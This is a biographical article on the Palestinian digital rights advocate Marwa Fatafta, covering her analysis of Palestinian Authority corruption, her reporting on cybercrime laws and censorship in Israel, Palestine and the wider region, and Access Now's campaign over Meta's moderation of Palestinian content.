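# Marwa Fatafta: career and public work of a Palestinian digital rights advocate

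## Education, first jobs and writing on Palestinian government

Marwa Fatafta is a Palestinian writer and policy analyst based in Berlin. She is known for writing and campaigning about online censorship and surveillance in the Middle East and North Africa (MENA), and more recently about the role of large technology companies in the war in Gaza. She came to these subjects from anti-corruption work, and her main early policy paper is about the Palestinian government.

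Digital rights are human rights, such as free expression and privacy, applied online and to digital technology. Access Now, where Fatafta now directs policy and advocacy for the region, is an international non-profit that has campaigned for these rights since 2009. It also runs a security helpline for activists and journalists and hosts the RightsCon conference. Her earlier employer, Transparency International, is an anti-corruption organisation with a secretariat in Berlin and a Palestinian chapter called AMAN. It scores countries each year on public sector corruption. *CPI 2024 for the Middle East & North Africa* blames the region's poor results mostly on the near-absolute control of political leaders. Al-Shabaka, which published most of the work discussed in this section, is a Palestinian policy network that issues briefs and commentary by its member analysts.

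The Palestinian Authority (PA) governs parts of the West Bank. It was created in 1994 under the Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), the umbrella body that represents Palestinians internationally. The PA was meant to be an interim government that would run the West Bank and Gaza for five years, until a Palestinian state replaced it, but no state followed. The party Fatah, under President Mahmoud Abbas, dominates both the PA and the PLO. Its Islamist rival Hamas won the legislative elections of 2006 and seized Gaza the following year.

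### Studies and early career

Fatafta went to the United States as a Fulbright scholar and earned an MA in International Relations at Syracuse University's Maxwell School of Citizenship and Public Affairs, according to Access Now's staff profile. She also worked as communications manager at the British Consulate-General in Jerusalem. Her published biographies don't give years for the degree or the job, so they don't show which came first.

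Her next known position was at Transparency International's secretariat. Global Voices, a citizen-media network she wrote for, described her in a contributor's note from about 2017 as working at the secretariat by day and researching a second master's thesis in the evening. By the time of a later contributor's note, which lists a post on the 2018 Gaza border protests, she had become Transparency International's MENA regional adviser and held the second degree, an MA in Development and Governance from the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany. As adviser she worked on governance, corruption, accountability and the freedom of civil society in the Arab world. She also coordinated regional and global efforts to bring gender into anti-corruption policies and norms, according to an undated online profile headed *Marwa Fatafta*.

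Public sources give no start date for Fatafta's job at Transparency International, but they narrow down when she left. In early 2019, the reporter Megan Giovannetti quoted her in Middle East Eye as the organisation's MENA director, though her biographies all give the title as "adviser". By August 2020, when Fatafta, Tartir and colleagues (2020) published *Reclaiming the PLO, Re-Engaging Youth*, she was MENA policy manager at Access Now.

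Giovannetti's article appeared just after the PA's prime minister, Rami Hamdallah, resigned. Fatafta told her that the push for a new government offered only "a perception of political change", because Fatah had captured the system and would continue to dominate it, as Fatafta had already argued at length.

### The brief on neopatrimonialism

Fatafta wrote *Neopatrimonialism, Corruption, and the Palestinian Authority* for Al-Shabaka in 2018. She gave that year in a later literature review, and the paper mentions a meeting in May 2018. She begins with a survey in which Palestinians ranked corruption as their second-largest problem, behind the economy and ahead of the Israeli occupation.

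Fatafta defines neopatrimonialism as a hybrid system in which informal politics and networks of patronage and kinship override formal state structures, laws and regulations. The system is held together by loyalty to the people at the top, rather than by merit or administrative rank as in an ordinary civil service. The concept explains why a government can have most of the right institutions on paper and still answer to nobody. Fatafta quotes the political scientist Nathan Brown, who called Palestine a model liberal democracy with one significant flaw, "that it does not exist".

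Others had seen the PA this way before her. Her literature review in *Reclaiming the PLO* includes an older article by Rex Brynen, who argued that Palestinian nepotism comes from leaders using resources to hold a ruling coalition together, not from Arab political culture. *Corruption in Palestine*, an earlier Al-Shabaka brief by Tariq Dana, also treated the problem as structural. In a later study for the al-Zaytouna Centre, Bader (2021) drew on interviews and the PA's own publications and found that the neopatrimonial system had lasted from 1994 to 2020.

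Fatafta begins her evidence with presidential decrees. The PA's parliament, the Palestinian Legislative Council, stopped functioning in 2007, and Abbas has since made law by decree, often without proper public consultation. The PA's 2017 cybercrime law was made this way. In April 2017, judges, lawyers and prosecutors protested in Ramallah against a draft amendment that would have let the president appoint the heads of the High Judicial Council and of a committee overseeing judges. Fatafta also cites Sami Sarsour, a former chief justice, who signed an undated letter of resignation shortly before he took the oath, so that anyone holding the letter could end his term by filling in the date.

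The second body of evidence concerns jobs and money. Fatafta writes that the PA does not publicly post descriptions of senior positions or set open criteria for pay and promotion. AMAN found that the heads of some public bodies received more in salary and bonuses than the president, whose pay the law fixes at $10,000 a month. Abbas also used the payroll as punishment in 2017, when he forced 6,145 PA employees in Gaza into early retirement to press Hamas to give up the territory. The PA had roughly 50,000 employees there and went on paying them at a reduced rate, which Fatafta interprets as payment for their loyalty. Abbas also cut payments to Israel for Gaza's electricity, which left two million people with about four hours of power a day. AMAN's operations director described a similar payroll case to Giovannetti: almost 200 employees of the PA-owned Palestinian Airlines were still drawing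 salaries in the occupied territory, and had received raises, although the territory had had no working airport since 2001.

In September 2016, the PA signed a deal that settled its $550 million debt to the Israel Electric Corporation and aimed to give the PA responsibility for the West Bank's electricity. The PA celebrated the deal as a national victory but kept its terms confidential, despite demands from civil society, the media and Palestinian electricity companies. The PA's water authority likewise excluded Palestinian experts from consultation on a Red Sea–Dead Sea agreement with Jordan and Israel. These cases are good evidence that the public cannot check the executive, but they support the thesis less than the decrees and the payroll do, because a government can be secretive without being a patronage network.

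Fatafta mentions the occupation throughout the brief but does not try to separate its effects from those of patronage, which leaves unclear how much of this the PA could change while Israel controls the territory. George Giacaman, a professor at Birzeit University and a member of AMAN's board, told Giovannetti that the PA "is captive to the Israeli government" and works within the limits Israel sets. In discussing farming, for example, Fatafta cites a finding by Alaa Tartir, another Al-Shabaka analyst, that agriculture received 1% of the PA's budget between 2001 and 2005. She presents the sector's decline from about 13.3% of GDP in 1994 to 5.9% in 2011 as a consequence. Israeli limits on Palestinian water use also hold farming back, so the budget cannot fully explain the decline.

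### Why donor-led reform fails, and what should replace it

The PA has announced reforms repeatedly since the second intifada, the uprising that began in 2000. Fatafta argues that they failed because they came from a government that depends on foreign aid and answers to its donors. The American and European donors put security first, which in her account meant Israel's security. The security sector received 28% of the PA's annual budget, at the expense of health, education and agriculture.

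She then examines donors' attempts to change the structure. In 2003 the United States and the European Union pushed for a stronger prime minister to reduce the power of Yasser Arafat, then president. The new office had no political base, and its holder could only carry out what the president and Fatah wanted. Salam Fayyad, whom donors admired, faced the same limits after becoming prime minister in 2007. Senior Fatah figures blamed him for the PA's troubles, and Abbas, who saw Fayyad's foreign backing as a threat, did not defend him and overruled some of his decisions. Fayyad's reforms stayed technical and administrative, so they left the patronage system in place.

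Finally, she objects that donors favor some Palestinian leaders over others. The United States withdrew funds when Hamas won the 2006 election and later tried to reverse Fayyad's resignation. She adds that each round of reform strengthens the PA at the expense of the PLO, which sidelines the millions of Palestinians abroad who cannot vote in PA elections.

Fatafta proposes three remedies:

- **Decentralisation and separation of powers.** Local and grassroots leaders should take over some of the power that one party now holds. Her model is the collective leadership of the first intifada, the uprising of the late 1980s.
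- **Vertical and horizontal accountability.** The vertical kind lets the public question its leaders, through elections but also through public hearings, shadow councils and a free press. The horizontal kind comes from bodies such as an independent parliament and independent auditors.
- **An end to impunity.** AMAN already runs a hotline for reporting corruption, but people will not use it if nothing follows. It needs solid anti-corruption laws and independent courts behind it.

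She admits that the PA already has some of these institutions and that patronage has made them useless, so she puts breaking up power first. She does not explain who would make Abbas and Fatah give it up. Fatafta looks to young Palestinians in the occupied territories, Israel and the diaspora to start a national debate, and concedes that this would take "a massive effort".

She returned to the subject in 2020, when she and Tartir led the Al-Shabaka project behind *Reclaiming the PLO*. They also called for a new generation of leaders in *Why Palestinians Need to Reclaim the PLO* (2020), published in the magazine Foreign Policy. In her own chapter, which Al-Shabaka reissued that December as *Palestinians and their Leadership* (2020), she argued for separating the PLO from the PA and making the PLO accountable. This was a firmer commitment to the PLO than in 2018, when she had doubted that any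 central authority could represent Palestinians everywhere.

### The case for reforming the existing Authority

Neumann and al-Omari (2024) argue in detail for the contrary view, that outside pressure can repair the PA, in *Reforming the Palestinian Authority*, a paper for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, an American think tank. Neomi Neumann formerly headed the research unit of Shin Bet, Israel's internal security agency, and Ghaith al-Omari is a former PA negotiator. They wrote nine months into the Gaza war, when governments were asking who would run the territory afterwards.

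Like Fatafta, they say President Abbas has dissolved parliament, subordinated the courts and made loyalty the main route to advancement in Fatah. They cite a June 2024 poll in which 90% of Palestinians wanted him to resign. But they conclude that outsiders must force the PA's leaders to reform because they will not do so themselves. Under their plan, the United States would assemble a coalition that included Arab states, set benchmarks and tie aid to them. Abbas would have to be persuaded to step down. Most executive power would then pass to the prime minister and cabinet, as the PA's Basic Law already provides, and the interior minister would take charge of the relevant security forces.

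Fatafta disagrees most clearly with Neumann and al-Omari about Fayyad. Neumann and al-Omari see his years in office, from 2007 to 2013, as proof that pressure works. President George W. Bush demanded reform in 2002, an international coalition followed up, and under Fayyad the PA significantly improved its public finances, security and administration. Later prime ministers reversed many of these gains once foreign attention had moved on. Fatafta argues that Fayyad had no power of his own and that the system survived him. The improvements count against her claim that donor-led reform achieves nothing, but the later reversals support her on whether such reform lasts. Neumann and al-Omari's answer is essentially to apply the same pressure for longer.

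Fatafta also disagrees with Neumann and al-Omari about elections. They want years of reform first, because they fear that an early vote would strengthen Hamas, as in 2006. Fatafta stresses that Hamas won that vote fairly, and she cites the American withdrawal of funds afterwards as a case of foreign governments dictating who holds power. She objects to the share of the budget that goes to security, while Neumann and al-Omari want larger and better-equipped forces that cooperate with Israel against armed groups. They also write that reform has minimal chances without a fundamental change in Israeli policy.

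Later work has complicated both positions. Nathan Brown, whom Fatafta had quoted in 2018, argued for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that reform began as a purely Palestinian project and gained ground when it won international support. This corrects her account, in which the pressure came mostly from abroad. But he also thinks the coalition behind reform broke up two decades ago and left a technocratic slogan. He wants a broader revival of Palestinian politics, which is closer to her conclusion than to the Washington Institute's. In *The Trouble with the Palestinian Authority*, Al Amine (October 2025) reported that President Donald Trump had made PA reform a condition of his plan for governing Gaza, and that the PA's recent corruption trials might have resulted more from such pressure than from any internal drive.

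Elections have made little progress either. In February 2026 Abbas decreed that Palestinians would vote in November for the Legislative Council and for the PLO's parliament, the Palestinian National Council. In October he postponed the legislative vote, citing Israeli obstacles. The National Council vote went ahead only in limited locations. Yara Hawari and Alaa Tartir described it in an Al-Shabaka article that November as little more than a way to select predetermined candidates.

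## From anti-corruption work to digital rights

In the year before her brief on the PA appeared, Fatafta reported on how the PA treated its online critics. She was still working for Transparency International, and the thesis for her second master's degree was about digital activism and non-violent resistance in Palestine, according to her early biography at Global Voices. She wrote for Global Voices in the same period, often for Advox, its section on online freedom of expression.

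Her published biographies don't explain why she changed fields, and the change seems to have been gradual. Her articles for Global Voices also covered a mass hunger strike in Israeli prisons, the PA's ban on a novel, and protests in Gaza against PA salary cuts. While she was still an adviser at Transparency International, her openDemocracy author page listed digital rights before governance among her subjects.

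### Israel's "Facebook bill"

The earliest article on her Global Voices page, *Israel Advances New ‘Facebook Bill’, Threatening Free Speech* (2017), is about a bill that had just passed its first reading in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. The bill would have allowed an administrative court, at the government's request, to order platforms such as Facebook and Twitter to remove posts that the court considered incitement to violence. Its sponsors, Justice Minister Ayelet Shaked and Public Security Minister Gilad Erdan, blamed social media for a wave of violence that began in October 2015 and killed at least 220 Palestinians and 30 Israelis.

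Facebook had agreed in 2016 to work with the government on incitement, but Shaked wanted to make cooperation compulsory. Erdan argued that "incitement leads to terrorism" and that platforms ignored some removal requests or responded slowly, according to IBTimes UK's *Israel ministers approve new 'Facebook bill' forcing companies to remove content*.

Fatafta objected that the bill defined threats to public and national security too vaguely, and she reported that Palestinians expected to remain the main target. She cited a count by 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights organisation, of 150 arrests for "incitement through social media" between October 2015 and January 2016. Her main example was the poet Dareen Tatour, whom Israeli police arrested over a poem on Facebook that called on Palestinians to resist. These arrests all took place under existing law, so they are better evidence of whom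 the police pursued than of what the bill would have added.

Some Israeli experts opposed the bill too. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proposed Facebook Bill* warned that a court could act after hearing only the state, without admissible evidence of a crime. It found no precedent in any other democratic country.

The Knesset did not adopt the bill, but in July 2017 it passed a different law that lets courts order internet providers to block websites. Judges don't have to explain these orders, and the evidence can stay secret. In December 2021, a ministerial committee approved a new version of the removal bill and sent it to the Knesset, as reported in JURIST's *Palestine rights groups warn against proposed Israel Facebook law* (2021).

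### Blocked websites and arrests over posts

The PA was meanwhile restricting speech in the West Bank. In *#FreeNassar* (2017), Fatafta reported the arrest of Nassar Jaradat, a 23-year-old student, on 8 June 2017 over a Facebook post. The post attacked Jibril Rajoub, a Fatah official who had said on Israeli television that the Western Wall in Jerusalem should remain under Israeli sovereignty. Prosecutors charged Jaradat with insulting and defaming public officials under Jordan's 1960 penal code, which still applies in the West Bank. He faced up to two years in prison. Fatafta warned that Israel might arrest him next, because Palestinians who leave one side's prisons often end up in the other's, a pattern activists call the "revolving door".

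Four days after that arrest, the PA's attorney general, Ahmad Barak, ordered internet providers to block news sites. Fatafta's article *Angered by Online Censorship, Palestinians Say #NoToBlocking* (2017) puts the initial number at 11 sites, linked to Hamas or to Mohammed Dahlan, a Fatah leader who had fallen out with Abbas. Local observers soon counted 22. The Committee to Protect Journalists (2017) dated the order to 15 June, but Al-Monitor's *Palestinian press groups blast ban on websites linked to Abbas rivals* (2017) reports that users lost access on 12 June, so Fatafta's date is more likely to be right.

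An official in Barak's office told the press that the sites had violated "rules of publication", but did not say which rules. A government spokesman later accused the sites of inciting sedition. Another official denied any political motive and mentioned pending cases for false news and slander. The PA did not make the charges or the legal basis public.

### The cybercrime law of June 2017

Abbas signed the PA's first cybercrime law by decree on 24 June 2017. The PA published it two weeks later and enforced it immediately, without the usual 30-day wait. *Measures Taken by Al Haq to Counter the Law by Decree*, by the Palestinian human rights organisation Al-Haq, adds that the journalists' syndicate, the bar association and internet providers had no chance to review the text, although the government's policy agenda promised partnership with civil society.

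Fatafta set out her objections in *Will Palestine's New Cybercrime Law Pave the Way for More Rights Violations?* She accepted that some of the law's targets deserved punishment, such as fraud, identity theft and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images). Her complaint was that it also punished speech in terms the PA could interpret as it wished:

| Article | Offence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Violating "public manners" online | A year in prison, a fine of up to $7,000, or both |
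| 20 | Publishing news that endangers state safety or public order | At least a year in prison, a fine of $1,400 to $7,000, or both; less for people who share it |
| 51 | Committing an online crime that harms "national unity" or "social harmony" | Three to 15 years of hard labour |

The law also required internet providers to keep users' data for at least three years and share it with security agencies. Prosecutors could ask a court to block a website within 24 hours, and Article 31 made it illegal to bypass a block. Fatafta noted that the law reached Palestinians living abroad, including activists with large audiences at home, but did not say whether the PA would seek their extradition. She based part of this analysis on a statement by SMEX, a group that tracks digital rights laws in the Arab world. Access Now, her later employer, shared her article on Twitter on 7 August, and CIVICUS Monitor's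 *Palestine’s cyber-crime law infringing on civic space* (2017) reproduced the post.

The next day, PA intelligence agents arrested five journalists across the West Bank and took their phones and laptops. Four worked with Hamas-affiliated outlets. The authorities accused all five of leaking information to unnamed "hostile entities". In *Palestinian Journalists Become First Targets of Controversial Cybercrime Law* (2017), Fatafta reported that the public prosecutor's office first denied any link to the new law and then cited Article 20. Relatives thought the PA was instead retaliating for Hamas's June arrest of a reporter for the PA's television channel in Gaza. The five were released on bail after about a week, without an indictment.

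In September the PA arrested Issa Amro, a human rights activist in Hebron, over a Facebook post criticising the arrest of a local radio director. Amro was already on trial before an Israeli military court on 18 counts, including disputed incitement charges. Fatafta's *Palestinian Human Rights Defender Arrested for a Facebook Post* (2017) lists the PA's charges as stirring sectarian tensions and insulting the president. She later wrote that prosecutors had charged him under Article 20, which doesn't match her first account.

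The law's defenders said the police needed it. A police spokesman told Al-Monitor (2017) that reported cybercrimes in the West Bank had risen from 502 in 2015 to 1,327 in 2016, and that earlier laws did not specifically address them. Some victims hoped the law would bring them protection and compensation, according to Al-Monitor's *Cybercrime law draws mixed reactions among Palestinians*. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Policing the Digital Sphere* also identifies a gap in the older laws, which mostly covered offences against physical property. These are good reasons for the articles on fraud and blackmail, but they do not explain why the law also punished harm to "social harmony", or why journalists were among the first arrested under it.

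Palestinian civil society groups campaigned against the law, and the PA's justice ministry opened talks on amending it. In a joint letter in December 2017, 7amleh, Amnesty International, Avaaz and Human Rights Watch told the PA that its new draft was better but still fell short of international standards. Amnesty published the letter as *Palestine: Reform restrictive cybercrime law* (2017).

The replacement law of May 2018 dropped Article 20, reduced the harsh penalties and removed offences based on terms such as "national unity". It also added an article protecting media and artistic freedom. But the Arab Reform Initiative found that the law kept excessive powers, including the power to block websites. Fatafta reported in *‘Incitement’ and ‘indecency’* that a court in Ramallah blocked 59 sites in October 2019 at the attorney general's request, citing national security, public order and "public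 manners". The PA had therefore removed some vague terms from its list of crimes, but its courts could still use similar terms to block websites.

### The 7amleh study

On 22 January 2018, 7amleh published Fatafta's longest early work on the subject, *Internet Freedoms in Palestine* (7amleh, 2018). 7amleh's director, Nadim Nashif, called it the first study of its kind and said it would form the basis of future advocacy. Fatafta reviewed cases that news outlets and civil society groups had already documented. She set no fixed timeframe, but most cases dated from 2015 to 2017. This method can show what kinds of restriction Palestinians faced but not how common they were, and it gives only weak support for her conclusion that internet freedoms were deteriorating "at a concerning speed".

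She begins with Israeli restrictions on Palestinian telecommunications. The Oslo Accords gave Palestinians the right to build independent communications systems, but Israel kept control of radio frequencies and equipment imports. It also restricted construction in Area C, which makes up more than 60% of the West Bank. When Fatafta wrote, the two Palestinian mobile operators still ran second-generation networks, while Israeli companies sold faster service to Palestinians in the West Bank. The World Bank estimated that Israeli restrictions had cost the Palestinian operators between $436 million and $1.2 billion from 2013 to 2015.

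Israel cited security, but Mashhour Abudaka, a former Palestinian communications minister, said the real motive was to protect Israeli phone companies. He also pointed out that the Oslo agreement lets Palestinians adopt their own equipment standards only once their network is fully independent of Israel's, which is hard to achieve without control over equipment. Gaza's only fibre-optic link to the world runs through Israel, and Fatafta argues that this makes Gaza's calls easy to monitor.

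#### Three governments

The study covers Israel, the PA and Hamas. Estimates of arrests over Facebook posts vary widely. Adalah, a legal centre for Palestinian citizens of Israel, counted about 400 in two years, while the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported 800 arrests by Israel and the PA together.

Fatafta also described algorithmic policing years before her work on military AI. She relied on an April 2017 Haaretz report on an Israeli system that scanned Palestinians' Facebook accounts for words such as *shaheed* (martyr) and Al-Quds (Jerusalem), then flagged people who might carry out an attack. She objected that the resulting arrests lacked solid evidence of a crime. Her example was a Palestinian man whom Israeli police detained after Facebook mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". The case shows the danger of relying on automated output, but she gave no evidence that the police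 system had flagged him.

The study's material on the Palestinian Authority mostly extends her Global Voices reporting. It describes security officers demanding passwords from journalists during interrogation. The study's list of websites blocked in 2017 is careless. The text gives a total of 29 sites, but the list has 28 entries, including one repeat, and dates 25 of the blocks to 2016.

Hamas used similar methods in Gaza, where its 2009 amendment to the penal code had made "misuse of technology" a crime. One activist, Mohammad al-Talowli, was convicted of this for criticising a Hamas leader on Facebook. Hamas released him on bail of $165, on condition that he stop criticising the movement online and stop organising protests. Breaking those terms would have cost him more than $27,000.

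#### Companies and women online

Fatafta gives Facebook more attention than the other companies. Days after its representatives met Israeli officials in September 2016, Facebook suspended the accounts of editors at two Palestinian news outlets, then apologised and called the suspensions a mistake. Many Palestinians believed the meeting had caused them. The timing is consistent with this, but Fatafta has no direct evidence that Israel requested these suspensions. She has better evidence of routine cooperation, because Shaked said Facebook had acted on 95% of the government's removal requests.

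Fatafta criticizes PayPal for its access policy rather than its moderation decisions, because the company served Israeli settlers in the West Bank but refused to open its service to Palestinians there. On Google Maps, she reports the accusation that Google had deleted the label "Palestine" and the company's reply that the label had never existed, though a bug had removed "West Bank" and "Gaza Strip".

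The section on women is mainly about blackmail. In one case, a man hacked the Facebook account of a woman in Hebron, stole her private photos and extorted 10,000 shekels and 250 grams of gold from her before she went to the police. Many victims stay silent for fear of scandal. In a 7amleh poll, 39.8% of women felt safe sharing personal information and photos on social media, compared with 56.2% of men. Here Fatafta treats the police partly as a source of help, describing a campaign by an all-female unit in Gaza whose workshops and outreach reached almost 9,000 women.

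Police figures are a weak guide to the scale of the problem because victims stay silent and the reported totals conflict. Fatafta cites 850 cases in the first quarter of 2017, but the police spokesman told Al-Monitor there were 700 in the whole first half of that year.

She recommends more research on online violence against women, digital security training and continued monitoring of all three governments. She also wants campaigners to expose bias at technology companies, since public pressure had already made some of them reverse decisions. She demands the same transparency and accountability from these companies that she had demanded from the PA.

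Fatafta later joined 7amleh's advisory board. A 2021 biography, *Marwa Fatafta*, lists her as a member but doesn't give the date she joined. She and Nashif also discussed censorship by Israel, the PA and Hamas in an Al-Shabaka policy lab, *Digital Censorship in the Palestinian Context*.

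## Leading Access Now's work in the Middle East and North Africa

Fatafta joined Access Now between early 2019, when Giovannetti quoted her as a Transparency International official, and April 2020. She probably joined towards the end of that period, because the oldest items on *Marwa Fatafta*, her profile on Access Now's site, date from 7 April 2020. On that day, Access Now and 29 other organisations called on the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Oman and Qatar to lift their bans on internet calls through apps such as WhatsApp and Skype. Access Now's announcement, *Global civil society urges Gulf countries to unblock internet calling services*, quotes Fatafta as its MENA policy manager.

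Fatafta was still MENA policy manager in late 2021. By September 2022 she was MENA policy and advocacy manager, her title in Access Now's *U.S. Must Stand Up To Human Rights Abuses In MENA*, where she criticised President Joe Biden for not demanding accountability from the Saudi crown prince. An undated biography at the think tank New America, *Marwa Fatafta*, lists that post and a second, interim director of policy and international programs. She must have held the interim post between late 2021 and May 2024, because by May 2024 she was introducing herself as MENA policy and advocacy director, in the interview *A Perspective on Meta's Moderation of Palestinian Voices* (Hendrix, 2024).

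Her Access Now profile, whose newest entry is from June 2026, still lists her as director. It also lists her as a policy analyst at Al-Shabaka and a member of the advisory bodies of the Tahrir Institute for Middle East Policy and Bread&Net, a regional digital rights conference. Some online biographies are out of date. New America's still lists her as interim director, and the 2021 biography includes a seat on 7amleh's advisory board that is missing from her current profile.

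The profile doesn't reliably show what Fatafta wrote. It lists joint letters, press releases and technical reports together, including a January 2025 appeal on Syria sanctions that Access Now signed with more than 160 other groups. A listing shows only that an item belongs to her field of work.

### An essay on the internet after the Arab Spring

Fatafta wrote *From Free Space to a Tool of Oppression* (2020) for the Tahrir Institute for Middle East Policy on the tenth anniversary of the Arab Spring uprisings. The essay begins with graffiti thanking Facebook, which protesters sprayed near the interior ministry in Tunis in 2011. Fatafta argues that every government in the region except Tunisia's then learned to use the same online spaces against its own citizens.

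She describes three government tactics, the first of which is criminalising speech. Egyptian prosecutors used counter-terrorism and cybercrime laws against activists and journalists, and later against young women who posted videos on TikTok. In Bahrain, an appeal court upheld a five-year sentence for the human rights defender Nabeel Rajab over tweets about civilian deaths in Yemen and torture in a Bahraini prison. Governments also blocked websites, including more than 600 in Egypt since 2017.

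The second tactic is to cut or slow the internet. Iraq shut it down intermittently for more than 50 days during the protests of late 2019. Bahrain cut internet access in the Shia village of Diraz from 7 pm to 1 am every night for a year to punish peaceful demonstrations. Jordan slowed Facebook's live video during protests, which is less obvious than a shutdown.

The third is surveillance. Fatafta's main example is Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO that can copy a phone's messages and passwords and switch on its microphone and camera. Pegasus targets included Ahmed Mansour, a human rights defender in the UAE, and the Moroccan journalist Omar Radi. She cites a UN expert's call for a moratorium on the sale and use of such technology, and says governments had made only modest progress on export controls.

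She then discusses the platforms under the heading "Profit over rights". Facebook had disabled thousands of Syrian accounts that documented war crimes, saying it was removing terrorist content, and YouTube had erased similar archives. She also writes that platforms can get "cozy" with dictators, but her example, Saudi Arabia's recruitment of two Twitter employees as spies, shows weak security at Twitter rather than a friendly relationship.

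The cases come from many countries and show that governments share these methods. Fatafta gives few figures that can be compared from year to year, so the cases do not show how far repression grew over the decade. Her work at Access Now has covered all four subjects.

### The removal of Palestinian posts in May 2021

In spring 2021 Palestinians protested against the eviction of families from Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem. Many users who posted about the protests lost their posts or accounts. In *Sheikh Jarrah*, Access Now's 7 May statement, 30 organisations accused Facebook, which owns Instagram, and Twitter of silencing the protesters and deleting evidence of abuse. They asked the companies to restore the posts, investigate the removals and publish the results. They also asked for data on requests from Israel's Cyber Unit, a government office that asks platforms to take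 down content without a court order.

Fighting between Israel and Hamas began days later and lasted until a ceasefire on 20 May. 7amleh (2021) documented 500 removals and restrictions within two weeks. Facebook blamed technical errors. On 10 June Access Now and its partners launched a campaign, announced in Access Now's *Global civil society coalition calls on Facebook to #StopSilencingPalestine*. They now demanded a full, independent and public audit of how Facebook moderated content about Israel and Palestine, and an account of where it used automation. Fatafta called the removals "the epitome of the tech companies' failure to protect their most vulnerable users".

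#### The BSR review

The campaigners got much of the audit they had asked for. In September 2021 the Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's moderation decisions, recommended an independent examination of possible bias in the moderation of Arabic and Hebrew content. The company, soon renamed Meta, commissioned it from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). BSR (2022) published the results on 22 September 2022.

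BSR interviewed Meta employees and affected users, and examined individual removals and internal data. It concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinians' rights to free expression, assembly, political participation and non-discrimination. Moderators had removed permitted posts and left up incitement against Palestinians and Israelis. Wrongful removals were more common per user in Arabic, while Meta missed more violations in Hebrew.

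The review traced much of this to how Meta had built its system:

- **Detection.** Meta had an algorithm, called a classifier, that looked for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the weeks before the crisis.
- **Dialect.** The Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, and posts may have gone to reviewers who did not know the dialect.
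- **Penalties.** A wrongful removal could leave a "strike" on a user's account that made later posts harder to find. The strike stayed unless the user appealed.
- **Terrorism rules.** Meta's policy on dangerous organisations draws on US terrorist lists, and it had no exception for praising a listed group's work in government. Since Hamas governed Gaza, Palestinians were more likely to break the rule in ordinary political talk.

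BSR also found that Facebook's explanation was partly true. A fault on 5 and 6 May stopped Instagram users around the world from resharing posts in their stories. But the most damaging error on record came from poor supervision. A contractor's employee, working from a US Treasury list that included the armed group Al-Aqsa Brigade, put the hashtag #AlAqsa on a block list. This hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, from search results in a week when Israeli police had entered it during prayers.

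BSR could not determine how much Arabic or Hebrew content broke Meta's rules, so it had no baseline for judging enforcement rates. It also considered Meta's internal data too unreliable to publish in detail. The review therefore explains the causes of the errors better than it measures the enforcement gap between the two languages.

#### The argument over intent

BSR found "unintentional bias" but no intentional bias. It used the term for policies that look neutral, or that exist to comply with the law, but affect some groups differently. Fatafta welcomed the review as confirmation, saying, "Now we have the receipts to prove it." But Access Now rejected the word "unintentional" because civil society groups had warned Meta about these effects for years.

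BSR and Access Now use the word "intentional" differently. BSR asked whether anyone at Meta had meant to harm Palestinians, while Access Now asked whether Meta had known that it was harming them. Years of warnings are good evidence of negligence, but they do not prove that Meta wanted to harm Palestinians.

Access Now also complained that BSR had ignored the requests Meta received from Israel's Cyber Unit, 90% of which Meta reportedly granted. BSR did not examine the effect of such requests in May 2021, but it recommended that Meta publish how many it receives from governments, and it named the Israeli State Attorney's Office.

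#### What Meta changed

BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta (2022) committed to ten and to parts of four more, promised to study six, and declined one, a proposal that it fund public research on counter-terrorism law and social media. It added that publishing this reply did not mean it accepted BSR's findings. By then it had launched a Hebrew classifier and tightened control of its block lists.

In its final update, in December 2025, Meta (2025) reported that it had fully implemented 16 recommendations. Since November 2024, for example, it had been sending Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. The total is generous because Meta's definition of "complete" includes partial implementation, and because the total includes four recommendations that Meta had previously listed under "no further action" because it was already following them.

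Meta dropped two other projects, citing higher priorities and limited resources. One would have given users more specific reasons for penalties, and the other would have tracked hate speech by target, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts. The recommendation on government requests was still in progress, with no publication date. Four and a half years after the Sheikh Jarrah statement, Meta had improved its handling of Arabic and Hebrew but had not met the demand for figures on government influence.

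The dispute had meanwhile intensified again after the Hamas attack of October 2023 and Israel's bombardment of Gaza. Access Now's *It's not a glitch* documented further removals. Meta replied that it never intends to suppress a community or point of view. Fatafta called the censorship "a feature, not a bug" in Access Now's announcement of the report. Campaigners met a Meta executive on 22 February 2024, and Access Now judged the company's later response inadequate.

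### Libya's cybercrime law

Much of Access Now's legal work in the region concerns cybercrime laws like the one the PA adopted in 2017. Libya's House of Representatives passed one on 26 October 2021, one day after the bill reached the floor and two months before a planned presidential election. Members of parliament and experts had leaked the text on social media, but the House did not consult Libyan or international civil society.

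In Access Now's *Libya’s Cybercrime Law*, a coalition objected that the law let the authorities monitor and censor social media "and any other technical platform" and block websites without a court order. It also objected that the law criminalized some online content under vague terms such as "public order" and "public morality". Fatafta said that governments cannot fight cybercrime by "muzzling, blocking, and surveilling speech". The coalition asked parliament to repeal the law and write a new one with civil society.

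Libya's parliament did not repeal the law. In October 2022, Access Now accused parliament of ignoring these warnings and "solidifying" the law, and asked it to scrap the law before anyone used it to deny people their rights. The objections concerned what the law permitted, so they did not depend on evidence of how Libya had enforced it. The warning was credible because the Palestinian Authority had already arrested journalists under a similarly worded law.

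Access Now continues to campaign against such laws. In January 2025 it called on the PA to unblock Al Jazeera's websites and let the channel work in the West Bank again. In July 2026 it warned that newer social media regulations in the region look legitimate but could increase state censorship.

### Spyware and hired hackers

Access Now's Digital Security Helpline investigates attacks on activists and journalists, and Fatafta's team uses the findings in its campaigns. In April 2026 the Helpline published *Espionage for repression*, a forensic report on attacks against the prominent Egyptian journalists and government critics Mostafa Al-A'sar and Ahmed Eltantawy. Fatafta's profile lists the report, but the Helpline did the investigation.

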